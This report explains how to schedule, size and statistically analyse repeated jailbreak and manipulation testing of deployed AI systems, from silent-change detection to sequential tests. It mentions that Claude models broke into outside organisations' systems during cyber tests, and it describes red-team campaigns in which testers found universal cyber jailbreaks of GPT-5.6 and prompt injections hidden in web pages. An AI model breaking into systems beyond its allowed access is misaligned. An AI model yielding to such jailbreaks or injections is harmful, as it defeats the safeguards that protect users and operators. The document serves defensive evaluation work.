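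An outside tester may not know that anything has changed. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) found significant shifts between 2020 and 2021 in 12 of 36 cases involving commercial machine-learning services. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of Grok on X in three incidents. Bugs at Anthropic that year degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

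A tester can notice such changes by sending the same harmless prompts repeatedly and comparing the distribution of replies. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared samples from commercial services with samples from the official Llama weights and found that 11 of 31 endpoints (the addresses where companies serve a model) produced different distributions. For a long series of tests, the tester can use the service's own earlier replies as the reference.

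A cheaper method uses log probabilities. Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some services reveal the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. They averaged each token's log probability over two sets of requests and calculated:

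S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the two sets, and n is the number of tokens. Because the values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, the test pools the requests and splits them at random many times. If random splits rarely give an S as large as the original two sets did, the model or the system that runs it has probably changed.

The team monitored 189 endpoints every hour for over four months, using a stricter rule to avoid false alarms. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints the team reached through the gateway OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

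Another method needs only the replies. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for harmless prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. If each token appears half the time before a change and only one appears afterwards, the distance between the two distributions is:

½ × (|0.5 − 1| + |0.5 − 0|) = 0.5

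If sampled only three times on one prompt, an unchanged model would give the same token every time in a quarter of cases, so the team averaged over five prompts and required the distance to stay high for at least four days. By this measure, eight of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

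Newer tests need less data. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one reply per prompt with several from a trusted copy of the model, and *API-TAIL* (2026) avoids generating those comparison replies. A provider can still make detection harder by mixing replies from several models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions that passing such a test doesn't certify that a service faithfully provides the model it advertises.

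These methods have two weaknesses for tracking manipulability. An alarm doesn't show whether the change made the system easier to manipulate, since a new graphics chip can set it off. And a filter that acts only on harmful requests may not change the reply to "x", so a provider could remove the filter without causing an alarm. Evaluators should therefore run a short safety check after an alarm, and nobody should treat the absence of an alarm as a safety result.

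### New attacks and changes to the test

New attacks can call for a new test even when the system hasn't changed, because a new class of attack can raise the success rate, as CAISI's red-teamers showed. A real incident or a bounty report (a paid report of a weakness from an outsider) is stronger evidence, because somebody has already broken the product. The tester should reproduce the attack and then try related ones, since the developer might otherwise fix only the exact messages in the report.

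A new version of the judge or the attacking model also requires action, even though it doesn't make the target system easier to manipulate. The tester can usually rescore stored replies with the new judge, and can run both the old and new attacking models on the reference target.

### The decision table

The table below sets out four levels of testing for the recipe assistant, with illustrative sizes.

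| Level | What the tester runs | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Nothing new on the assistant, but the tester records the change and its date | 0 |
| Short check | 100 anchor items once each, 20 conversations and 30 harmless requests | Up to 290 |
| Partial test | 250 items for the affected parts with ten attempts each, 50 conversations and 100 harmless requests | Up to 3,000 |
| Full test | Everything in the specification | Up to 14,700 |

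Suppose 4% of attacks succeeded in the last full test, and the tester moves from a short check to a partial test if at least nine of 100 attacks succeed. If the true rate is still 4%, the short check will lead to a partial test about 2% of the time. That chance rises to about 41% if the rate has doubled to 8%, and to more than 99% if it has reached 20%. The short check therefore reliably detects only large increases.

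Helm and colleagues got more information from small samples by also using stored replies from systems they had already tested. They tried to identify the most vulnerable quarter of their 100 system prompts. Their accuracy score was 0.73 with 10 test messages and 0.86 with 50, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.25 and a perfect result scores 1.

| Trigger | Level | What to focus on |
|---|---|---|
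| New or retrained model, including any fine-tuning | Full | All measures, with fresh labels for the judge |
| Compressed copy of the same model | Partial | Every attack class, on the copy and the original |
| New input type | Full | New items that use that input |
| New tool or lasting memory | Partial | Planted instructions, plus a short check of the old items |
| Changed safety rules in the system prompt | Partial | The rules that changed, and harmless requests |
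| Any other edit to the system prompt | Short | A sample of every attack class |
| Changed filter or filter threshold | Partial | The topics that the filter covers, and harmless requests |
| Changed reasoning mode, temperature or reply length | Partial | Conversations and repeated attempts |
| Alarm from the silent-change monitor | Short | A sample of every attack class |
| Change to price or page design only | None | |
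| New attack class | Partial | That class, on the current system |
| Variant of a known attack | None | Add it to the renewed set |
| Incident or confirmed bounty report | Partial | The reported attack and related ones |
| New judge | None | Rescore stored replies and label a sample |
| New attacking model | Partial | Old and new attackers on the reference target |
| Leaked or faulty test item | None | Remove it and recalculate earlier scores |

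If several triggers occur together, the tester should use the highest level and, where possible, test each change separately. Laws and company policies may add other triggers.

### Three cases

Suppose the supplier of the school's output filter releases an update. This calls for a partial test, which can start with the stored replies from the last round, including those the old filter blocked. The tester runs them through both filters and reads every reply on which the two disagree. This takes little effort and may reveal an obvious mistake. Old replies can't show how attackers will adapt, so the tester still needs fresh attacks and conversations, as well as harmless requests to see whether the new filter blocks ordinary cookery questions.

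Next, the school lets the assistant search the web. The tester writes new items with instructions hidden in web pages and counts only the pages the assistant opens. There is no earlier score to compare with, so the first result becomes the baseline. The tester also needs to run a short check of the old items, because instructions for using the tool may have changed how the assistant handles ordinary messages. If the assistant can also send emails or spend money, a hijacking could do much more harm, so a full test is justified.

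Finally, the school replaces the model with a retrained version. The tester runs the regression suite first, because a full test is hardly worth running if old jailbreaks work again. If the new model passes, the tester runs the full test on both versions in the same week, tuning the attacks from scratch for each so that the comparison is fair.

### Testing the rule against its two failures

The first mistake is to retest after every change. Suppose that in six months the school makes 24 minor edits to the system prompt, updates its filter six times, adds one tool and replaces the model once, while the monitor raises two alarms. Running a full test after all 34 events would take about 500,000 messages, while following the table would take fewer than 45,000. Following the table would also expose the anchor items to the model's developer less often, which lowers the risk of leakage. The drawback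 is an occasional unnecessary partial test, since 26 short checks have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Running a new test whenever individual replies change would bring back much of the cost of testing. Kaya found that even 8-bit copies, whose overall rates barely differed from the originals', changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of requests. Further testing should therefore follow a change in the overall rate, unless a single failure is severe enough to justify it.

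The opposite mistake is to miss a small change that has a large effect. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples looks minor, but the table lists it as needing a full test. Compression and Grok's reasoning switch both need a partial test, even if the system's ordinary answers look the same. A short check would probably catch a system prompt that raised the success rate from 22% to 80%, but it would probably miss a rise like the one in Qwen's 4-bit copy, which was only six points by the judge's count and appeared under one kind of attack, so compressed copies need a partial test of every class.

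Short checks can also miss a series of small changes. If each of the 24 edits added a quarter of a percentage point, the success rate would rise from 4% to 10%, and no single edit would stand out. The tester should therefore compare each short check with the last full test instead of with the previous check.

No list of triggers can cover a change that nobody announces and the monitor can't detect, such as a provider loosening a filter that acts only on harmful requests. The tester has to find these changes by running some tests on a fixed schedule, even when nothing seems to have happened.

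## Setting the schedule

A tester can look for unannounced changes by running the full test on fixed dates or by sending a few attacks every day. Both methods can miss some changes, and so can testing only after known events. The table below compares all three methods on the same three changes during an invented year at the cookery school.

| What happens | Full test on 1 January and 1 July | Test after every known event | 200 attacks every day |
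|---|---|---|---|
| On 10 February, a supplier loosens the output filter without telling anyone | Found on 1 July, after 20 weeks | Missed | Found within days if the effect is large |
| On 1 April, attackers discover a new class of attack | Found on 1 July if the test includes an adaptive attacker | Missed until somebody reports it | Missed until the tester adds the new class |
| On 20 August, the school installs a retrained model that is easier to manipulate | Found the following January | Found before the release | Found within days, but customers are already using the model |

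Tests on fixed dates find a change half an interval late on average, so testing every six months means an average delay of three months. A shorter interval reduces the delay but leaves less time to do the work well. Anthropic (2026) describes this problem with its first safety policy, which called for tests of dangerous capabilities every three months. In 2024 the company finished a round three days late and reported that the extra time had improved the tests. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

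Daily sampling is useful only if the tester sends attacks, because a random sample of customers' conversations would contain too few failures. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, OpenAI reran past ChatGPT conversations with the new model to forecast how often replies would break the company's rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies. At that rate, a tester who read 200 replies a day would see about six harassment violations in a year.

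### A tiered schedule

The methods miss different changes, so it makes sense to combine them. The sizes here are for an invented company whose full test is somewhat smaller than the school's.

| Test | When to run it | Size | What it should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily check | Every day, at random times | 200 prompts | Large, sudden changes that nobody announced |
| Full test | Before each release, and after six months without one | 10,000 prompts | Differences between versions for each class of attack |
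| Campaign with adaptive attackers | Every three months | 40 expert hours | Attacks that the prepared sets lack |
| Unscheduled test | After an incident | As the decision table sets out | Whether the reported attack and related ones still work |

If 4% of attacks normally succeed, the daily check will record about eight successes. A broken filter that raised the rate to 20% would produce about 40, which the tester would notice on the first day. A rise to 6% would produce about 12, which could easily happen by chance on any day. But over 30 days the expected total would rise from 240 to 360, so the daily results are worth adding up. The plan also needs a rule for when to act, since a check that runs every day will sometimes raise a false alarm.

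Running checks at random times helps catch faults that come and go or affect only some servers. For example, a check sent in a single burst could have missed the 2025 bugs at Anthropic.

The campaigns should keep to fixed dates even when a release is close. If the company always moved them to the week before a release, nobody would search for new attacks during long gaps between releases.

### What a year costs

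Suppose the company releases five versions in a year. The daily checks use 73,000 prompts and the release tests use another 50,000, for a total of 123,000. Four 40-hour campaigns take 160 hours of expert time.

That leaves out the time people spend checking the judge. If the judge flags 4% of the replies and a person spends two minutes reading each one, the checking takes 164 hours a year, slightly longer than the campaigns. The company also needs a reserve for incidents. Four partial tests of 3,000 prompts each would add about 10% to the number of prompts.

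The next table compares two ways of halving the main budget. The 95% margins of error are calculated for a true success rate of 4%, with every prompt treated as an independent trial.

| | Full budget | Everything halved | Half the budget, with release tests protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts a day | 200 | 100 | 31 |
| Margin on a week of daily checks | ±1.0 point | ±1.5 points | ±2.6 points |
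| Prompts in each of five release tests | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Margin for one of ten equal groups of attacks in a release test | ±1.2 points | ±1.7 points | ±1.2 points |
| Campaigns of 40 hours | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Time between campaigns | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |

Halving the number of prompts widens the margins of error by only about 40%. Halving the number of campaigns is worse, because a weakness that only an expert would find then goes unnoticed, on average, for at least three months instead of six weeks. The company could keep all four dates by shortening each campaign to 20 hours, but it would then miss any jailbreak that takes 30 hours to find.

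Unfortunately, the campaigns also account for most of the cost. If a prompt costs 2 cents including the judge, an expert hour $150 and an hour of reading $40, the campaigns cost $24,000 of a total of about $33,000. Halving the number of prompts throughout saves about $4,500, mostly in reading time, while dropping two campaigns saves $12,000. A company that has to save more than it can by cutting prompts could replace one campaign with an automated attacker, as long as it reports the attacker's results separately.

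### What rules and company policies require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models, and its Safety and Security chapter applies to those that pose "systemic risk". Companies that sign it accept that they should evaluate a model throughout its life and continuously assess whether their safeguards work. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a sequence of lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists incident tracking and reporting among the continuing duties.

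Signing the code is voluntary but is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the chapter. A business that builds a chat assistant on someone else's model, like the cookery school, would normally have to set its own schedule.

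Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific about timing. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers what each model can do, the safeguards on it, and how well they work. But the interval applies to the report, so Anthropic could meet it without repeating every jailbreak test.

Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It publishes one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A weaker filter would not trigger either analysis and would generally be covered in the next Risk Report. Each report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a change made just after that date could go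 unreported for almost seven months.

One of Anthropic's commitments depends on this kind of tracking. The company plans to keep its filters against chemical and biological misuse at least as robust as an earlier generation, its first Constitutional Classifiers. To show that it has, it would have to test old and new filters against the same attacks or link the results of different tests.

OpenAI says it tests GPT-5.6 before launch, runs automated attacks continuously afterwards, and retests after fixing a reported jailbreak. It also ran a new assessment after a model update. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes two updated models with the same safeguards as in July. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and its capability tests at the highest. Testing safety at low settings seems sensible, since Cisco found Grok much easier to manipulate with reasoning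 off. The same safeguards may not protect an updated model equally well. One of them monitors activity inside the model, and OpenAI has to train it separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ.

| | Interval | Trigger | Safeguards or capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Evaluation throughout the model's life | Trigger points in development, and before the model goes on the market | Both |
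| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | A significantly more capable or riskier model | Both in the report, but the triggers depend on the model |
| OpenAI's practice for GPT-5.6 | Continuous automated attacks after launch | New or updated model, or a reported jailbreak | Both |

Outside review can take months. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and the research nonprofit METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. The review covers the models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. It deals with AI that speeds up AI research, so it can't replace an outside test of the safeguards against misuse.

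Anthropic's rule for compulsory outside review shows why a trigger needs precise wording. The rule applies when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. A trigger should therefore specify whether forecasts count or only results from existing models do.

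### How outsiders tested GPT-5.6

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds before launch. In each round, AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. Unlike real attackers, the testers had "grey box" access, which let them see part of how the safeguards worked. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the filters had classified each message.

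AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. The testers often needed only hours to develop a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks did not seem to make the model less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

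A company that had promised to wait for a testing round with no universal jailbreaks would still have been waiting. AISI had also broken the previous model's cyber safeguards, using a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Yet OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. Both can be true because filters can stop far more ordinary misuse even if an expert can still bypass them.

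OpenAI's account of the AISI rounds doesn't say how many there were or how many hours each jailbreak took. Those figures would help show whether the fixes were working. If the first jailbreak took two hours and the last took 30, the safeguards had probably improved, even though the attackers succeeded in every round.

Four private organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June, and OpenAI fixed every problem they found before launch. OpenAI has worked with its testers over many launches, so they bring experience from earlier rounds. They also had more access to the safeguards than in any earlier round. If they broke GPT-5.6 faster than its predecessor, their experience or greater access could explain the difference.

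OpenAI's automated search used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The company used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to test the best universal jailbreak it found. With blocking turned off, the attacker completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the model's 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after further fixes. The 0% shows only that the fixes stopped this one attack, so it doesn't conflict with AISI finding new jailbreaks in every round. That limit is a reason to keep searching after launch, as OpenAI planned to do.

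### What limits the frequency

Expert time has been the main constraint. Bounties bring in more people, but somebody has to check what they send. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work. They recommended making reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique ID. Such reports would also be easier to add to a regression suite.

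Automation may relax this limit. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the goal on 6 October. It compared its automated system with bounties held between April and September, using eight questions and three generations of its filters against biological weapons misuse. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic says the system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

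This is Anthropic's assessment of its own system, and it covers filters in only one domain. If the result holds elsewhere, a company could run a strong adaptive attack before every release instead of every quarter. The filters seem to change often enough to justify this, since someone who tested only every six months could have missed one of those three generations.

Account restrictions can distort a series of measurements as well as interrupt it. OpenAI may investigate an account that repeatedly attempts prohibited cyber or biological tasks, and then ban it or block its requests more strictly. Suppose a tester sends 200 attacks a day from an ordinary account and the success rate falls from 4% to 1% in the second week. The provider may have improved the safeguards for everyone, or tightened them only for that account. The tester should arrange access with the provider in advance and get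 written confirmation that the test account has the same safeguards as a new customer's. If the provider agrees, the tester can also use a second account with no history of attacks as a check.

Rate limits matter most for full tests. If a service accepted only 1,000 prompts a day, a test of 10,000 would take ten days, and the provider might change the system before it finished. The tester should send the prompts in random order, so that a change affects every class of attack alike, and record when each one was sent.

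Repeated use also exposes the test items. If the daily check drew on an anchor set of 250 items, the tester would send each one 292 times a year. OpenAI's safety training for biology includes examples from production traffic, so items sent through an ordinary product could end up in training data. The daily check therefore needs its own pool of expendable items, and the tester should keep the anchor set for full tests. The daily pool will still become less useful over time as its items are exposed, so a falling rate on the daily check is weak evidence of improvement unless the full test confirms it.

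A schedule can also be interrupted for reasons unrelated to the attacks. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It announced on 31 August that they would resume under stricter rules for outside testers, including isolated test environments without internet access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. A tester who misses a round should leave a gap in the series and record the reason. If the new rules change what the attackers can do, testers also need to do a bridge run before adding the next result to the old series.

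## Telling a real change from chance

A tester comparing results from two rounds needs to work out whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. In the recipe test, 20 of 500 attacks succeeded in March and 40 of 500 in September, which gives a p-value of about 0.008. If the assistant hadn't changed, a gap at least this large would appear in about eight of every thousand such comparisons. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. A p-value doesn't account for systematic errors, such as a judge that raises more false alarms on the new version.

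### How many prompts a comparison needs

The tester should choose the number of prompts before the first round. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent prompts needed in each round is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power (the chance of detecting the change if it is real) at 80%.

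| Old rate | New rate | Prompts in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 4% | 6% | 1,860 |
| 4% | 8% | 550 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |

Many published tests are too small to detect the differences that matter at low rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight test suites and found that their statistical power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% ranged from about 15% to 59%.

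*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about jailbreak research, where test sets usually have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 42% to 58%. The paper also retests a published claim that OpenAI's o1 was better than existing models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. It compares o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts estimated from a graph.

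| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, automated judge | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| Harmless requests answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |
| Harmful requests refused, human judges | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The public data therefore didn't establish both halves of the claim, and the evidence for the half that seemed strong disappeared when people did the judging. Beyer and colleagues add that the original paper's conclusions still hold because it also used larger private datasets. Their test treats the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might have found more, but it can't be done from a graph of totals.

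Testing with more prompts can't remove every kind of noise. When Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 77% in their reference set-up, 85% with a different conversation template, 71% with weights stored in 8 bits and 47% without the system message. Each figure comes from 100 requests, so the gap between 77% and 85% could be chance, but the drop to 47% is far too large to be chance. A tester who changed the template between rounds could mistake its effect for a change in the model, however many prompts they used.

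Small sets of requests are still useful. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that 50 were enough to show that attacks adapted to each model reach very high success rates. A small set is also a sensible way to try out a new attack before running a full test.

A result of zero sets only an upper limit, as in FAR.AI's searches. Zero successes in 300 independent attempts still allows a true rate near 1%. The strength of the evidence from a result of zero also depends on which rates are being compared. By Kaur's formula, zero successes in 520 prompts favours a true rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but only weakly favours 0.05% over 0.1%, by 1.3 to 1.

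Better attacks can help more than extra prompts. Kaur gives the invented example of an attack campaign that breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. The campaign is nine times as likely to fail against a strong system as against a weak one. One failed campaign is therefore as much evidence that a system is strong as about 4,400 prompts with no unsafe response would be that its rate of unsafe responses is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. A campaign that broke weak and strong systems equally often would provide no evidence of which kind a system was, however high its success rate.

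### Testing both versions on the same prompts

The tester can get more from the same number of prompts by sending each one to both versions. Suppose 1,000 prompts give these results:

| | New version resists | New version gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version resists** | 935 | 25 |
| **Old version gives way** | 10 | 30 |

The success rate has risen from 4.0% to 5.5%. A test that ignores the pairing compares 40 successes with 55 and gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

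McNemar's test uses the pairing by looking only at the 35 prompts whose results differed between the two versions. The other 965 carry no information about the change, as *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) explains for a similar comparison. If the versions were equally easy to manipulate, each of the 35 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would then happen about 2% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.02.

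*MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses the paired test to compare two models on Yiddish grammar, notes that the test has more power because it controls for the difficulty of each item. Pairing also makes the estimate of the change more precise. The 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 2.7 points with pairing and from −0.4 to 3.4 without it.

This test requires the result for every prompt, not just the totals of 40 and 55. The tester also needs either access to the old version or its results from an earlier round with the same prompts, settings and judge. Some prompts will change result between identical runs, so it helps to run the old version twice and count them. If about 30 change, the 35 changes in the table are not unusual, and only their lopsided split suggests that the new version is weaker.

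### When prompts are not independent

All these calculations assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. Testers often make many prompts from one template, and a model that gives way to one variant will probably give way to others. If each template has m variants and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n prompts carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

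effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates with 20 variants each, and the correlation between results from the same template is 0.3. The effective number of independent prompts is then 1,000 / 6.7, or about 150, and the margin of error on a 4% success rate grows from ±1.2 points to about ±3.1.

Writing more variants of each template hardly helps, because even unlimited variants of 50 templates would be equivalent to only about 167 independent prompts. Using 500 templates with two variants each would raise the effective number to about 770 with the same amount of testing.

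The paired result can also lose statistical significance. If the changes between versions were as strongly correlated within templates as the results themselves, the p-value would rise from 0.02 to about 0.3. The changes may be less correlated than that, so the tester should estimate their correlation from the data.

Translations create the same problem. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* uses 199 harmful prompts, each in English and five Indian languages, for a total of 1,194 versions. The analysis groups the versions of each prompt together because treating them as independent would understate the error.

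*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses a method called a cluster bootstrap, which works without a formula for the correlation. For the recipe test, it would go like this:

1. Draw 50 templates at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and take all the variants of each.
2. Calculate the success rate, or the change between versions, for that selection.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

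Repeated attempts on one request are related too. If the recipe tester makes ten attempts on each of 500 requests, the 5,000 results aren't independent. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents, pooled three runs of each scenario and found 16 significant differences. When it used only one run, chosen at random, the three smallest differences were no longer significant. Even with the runs pooled, which gave about 252 results for each model and condition, the study couldn't reliably detect changes smaller than 10 to 13 points.

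### Variation between attacker runs

An adaptive attacker may find a good line of attack early in one run and miss it in the next. Mitra, who withdrew an earlier claim of statistical significance, ran the attacker three times on each Gemma model. Success rates ranged from 9.7% to 30.6% on Gemma 2 and from 32.9% to 35.2% on Gemma 3. A single run on each model could have shown a gap as small as 2.3 percentage points or as large as 25.5.

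Every run on Gemma 3 did better than every run on Gemma 2, but with only three runs on each model, a permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10. The test compares the observed difference with the differences from all 20 ways of dividing the six results into two groups of three. Two of those ways separate the high results from the low ones completely, one in each direction, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, however large the gap.

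The last column of this table gives the 95% margin of error on the difference between two models, assuming that runs on the same model vary with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Runs on each model | Ways to divide the results | Smallest possible p-value | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | ±11.3 points |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | ±8.7 points |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | ±7.3 points |

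Five runs on each model seems a reasonable minimum. Making each run longer is a poor substitute for more runs, because it measures the success of that run more precisely but doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

Pairing can also help here by removing variation that two runs share. *The Safety Operator* (2026) compared two system prompts in five pairs of runs, using the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) for both runs in a pair. Because five differences give only a rough idea of the spread, it multiplied the standard error by 2.776 instead of the usual 1.96. That correction assumes the differences follow a bell curve, which five pairs can't confirm. A permutation test avoids the assumption but needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level, since with five its smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

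### Repeated tests and alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. A company that runs 52 independent weekly tests at that level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and should expect two or three.

Comparing many models or attack classes at once has the same effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models in all 21 pairs and reports 14 significant differences without correcting for the number of comparisons. Most of the 14 are probably real, since chance alone would produce about one, but the results don't show which, if any, are due to chance.

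The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) makes 45 comparisons, so it requires a p-value below 0.0011. For 52 weekly tests, the threshold would be about 0.001. A stricter threshold makes real changes harder to detect, so a tester should choose a few main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as leads to check in the next round.

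For a daily check, choosing an alarm level directly is easier. If the check sends 200 prompts and 2% normally succeed, an average day has four successes.

| Alarm at | False alarms a year | Chance of an alarm on a day when the rate is 3% | Chance when the rate is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 successes | 18 | 25% | 92% |
| 10 successes | about 3 | 8% | 77% |
| 12 successes | 0.3 | 2% | 54% |

Setting the alarm at ten successes seems a good compromise. It would catch a rise to 6% on about three days in four, with only about a 5% chance of missing it two days in a row. After an alarm, the tester can send another 200 fresh prompts the same day and act only if they also produce at least ten successes. This second check would reduce false alarms to about one every 50 years and would require roughly 600 extra prompts a year.

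Weekly totals need their own alarm level. A normal week has 28 successes in 1,400 prompts, or 2%. An alarm set at 42 successes would go off by chance less than once every two years. If the success rate rose to 3%, the alarm would go off in about half of the weeks.

These figures assume independent prompts and a baseline that the tester knows exactly. If the daily prompts come from a few templates, the counts will vary more than the table allows for, so false alarms will be more common. The tester should first record several weeks with no known change to the model and set the alarm threshold based on how much the counts vary in that period.

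### Stopping a test early

If a tester checks the results ten times at equal intervals during a test, and stops as soon as they are significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. A sequential test accounts for these repeated checks.

Abraham Wald developed the classic sequential test for quality control in the 1940s. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a success rate is still 2% or has risen to 4%. The test tracks how likely the results so far would be at 4%, divided by how likely they would be at 2%. This ratio starts at 1. Each success doubles it, because success is twice as likely at 4%. Each failure multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. The tester reports a rise if the ratio reaches 16 and no rise if it falls to 0.21. These thresholds give about a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 4%.

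Four successes in the first four prompts would end the test, and so would 76 failures in a row. On average, the test needs roughly 200 to 300 prompts, compared with about 390 for a test of fixed size with the same error rates. (Both figures are well below 1,140 because they treat the 2% baseline as known and look only for a rise.)

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) describes a newer method that lets a tester use a familiar fixed-size test and still stop early. At each step, the tester calculates how likely the test is to reach significance by its planned end, assuming that the remaining data contain no real effect. If that probability is high enough, the tester can stop without exceeding the planned false-alarm rate.

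The UK AI Security Institute's free tool optstop stops testing when an estimate is precise enough, rather than when the evidence favours one hypothesis. Pilditch (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of stopping rule in *Knowing When to Stop*. After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval for each item, across repeated attempts, and for each group of items. This interval is the range that probably contains the true rate, given the data and the model's assumptions. By default, optstop stops when the 97% interval is less than 5 points wide. It can also stop when the interval has almost stopped narrowing.

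Pilditch tried it in nine settings, mostly with 200 items and ten attempts at each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and its scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The tests measured abilities such as mathematics and writing, where success rates were about 5% or higher, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work for rare jailbreaks.

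The default precision in optstop is too loose for tracking low attack success rates, which needs a much narrower interval. A rough calculation suggests that optstop could end a test after about 290 independent prompts if 4% of attacks succeed, but detecting a rise from 4% to 6% takes 1,860 prompts in each round.

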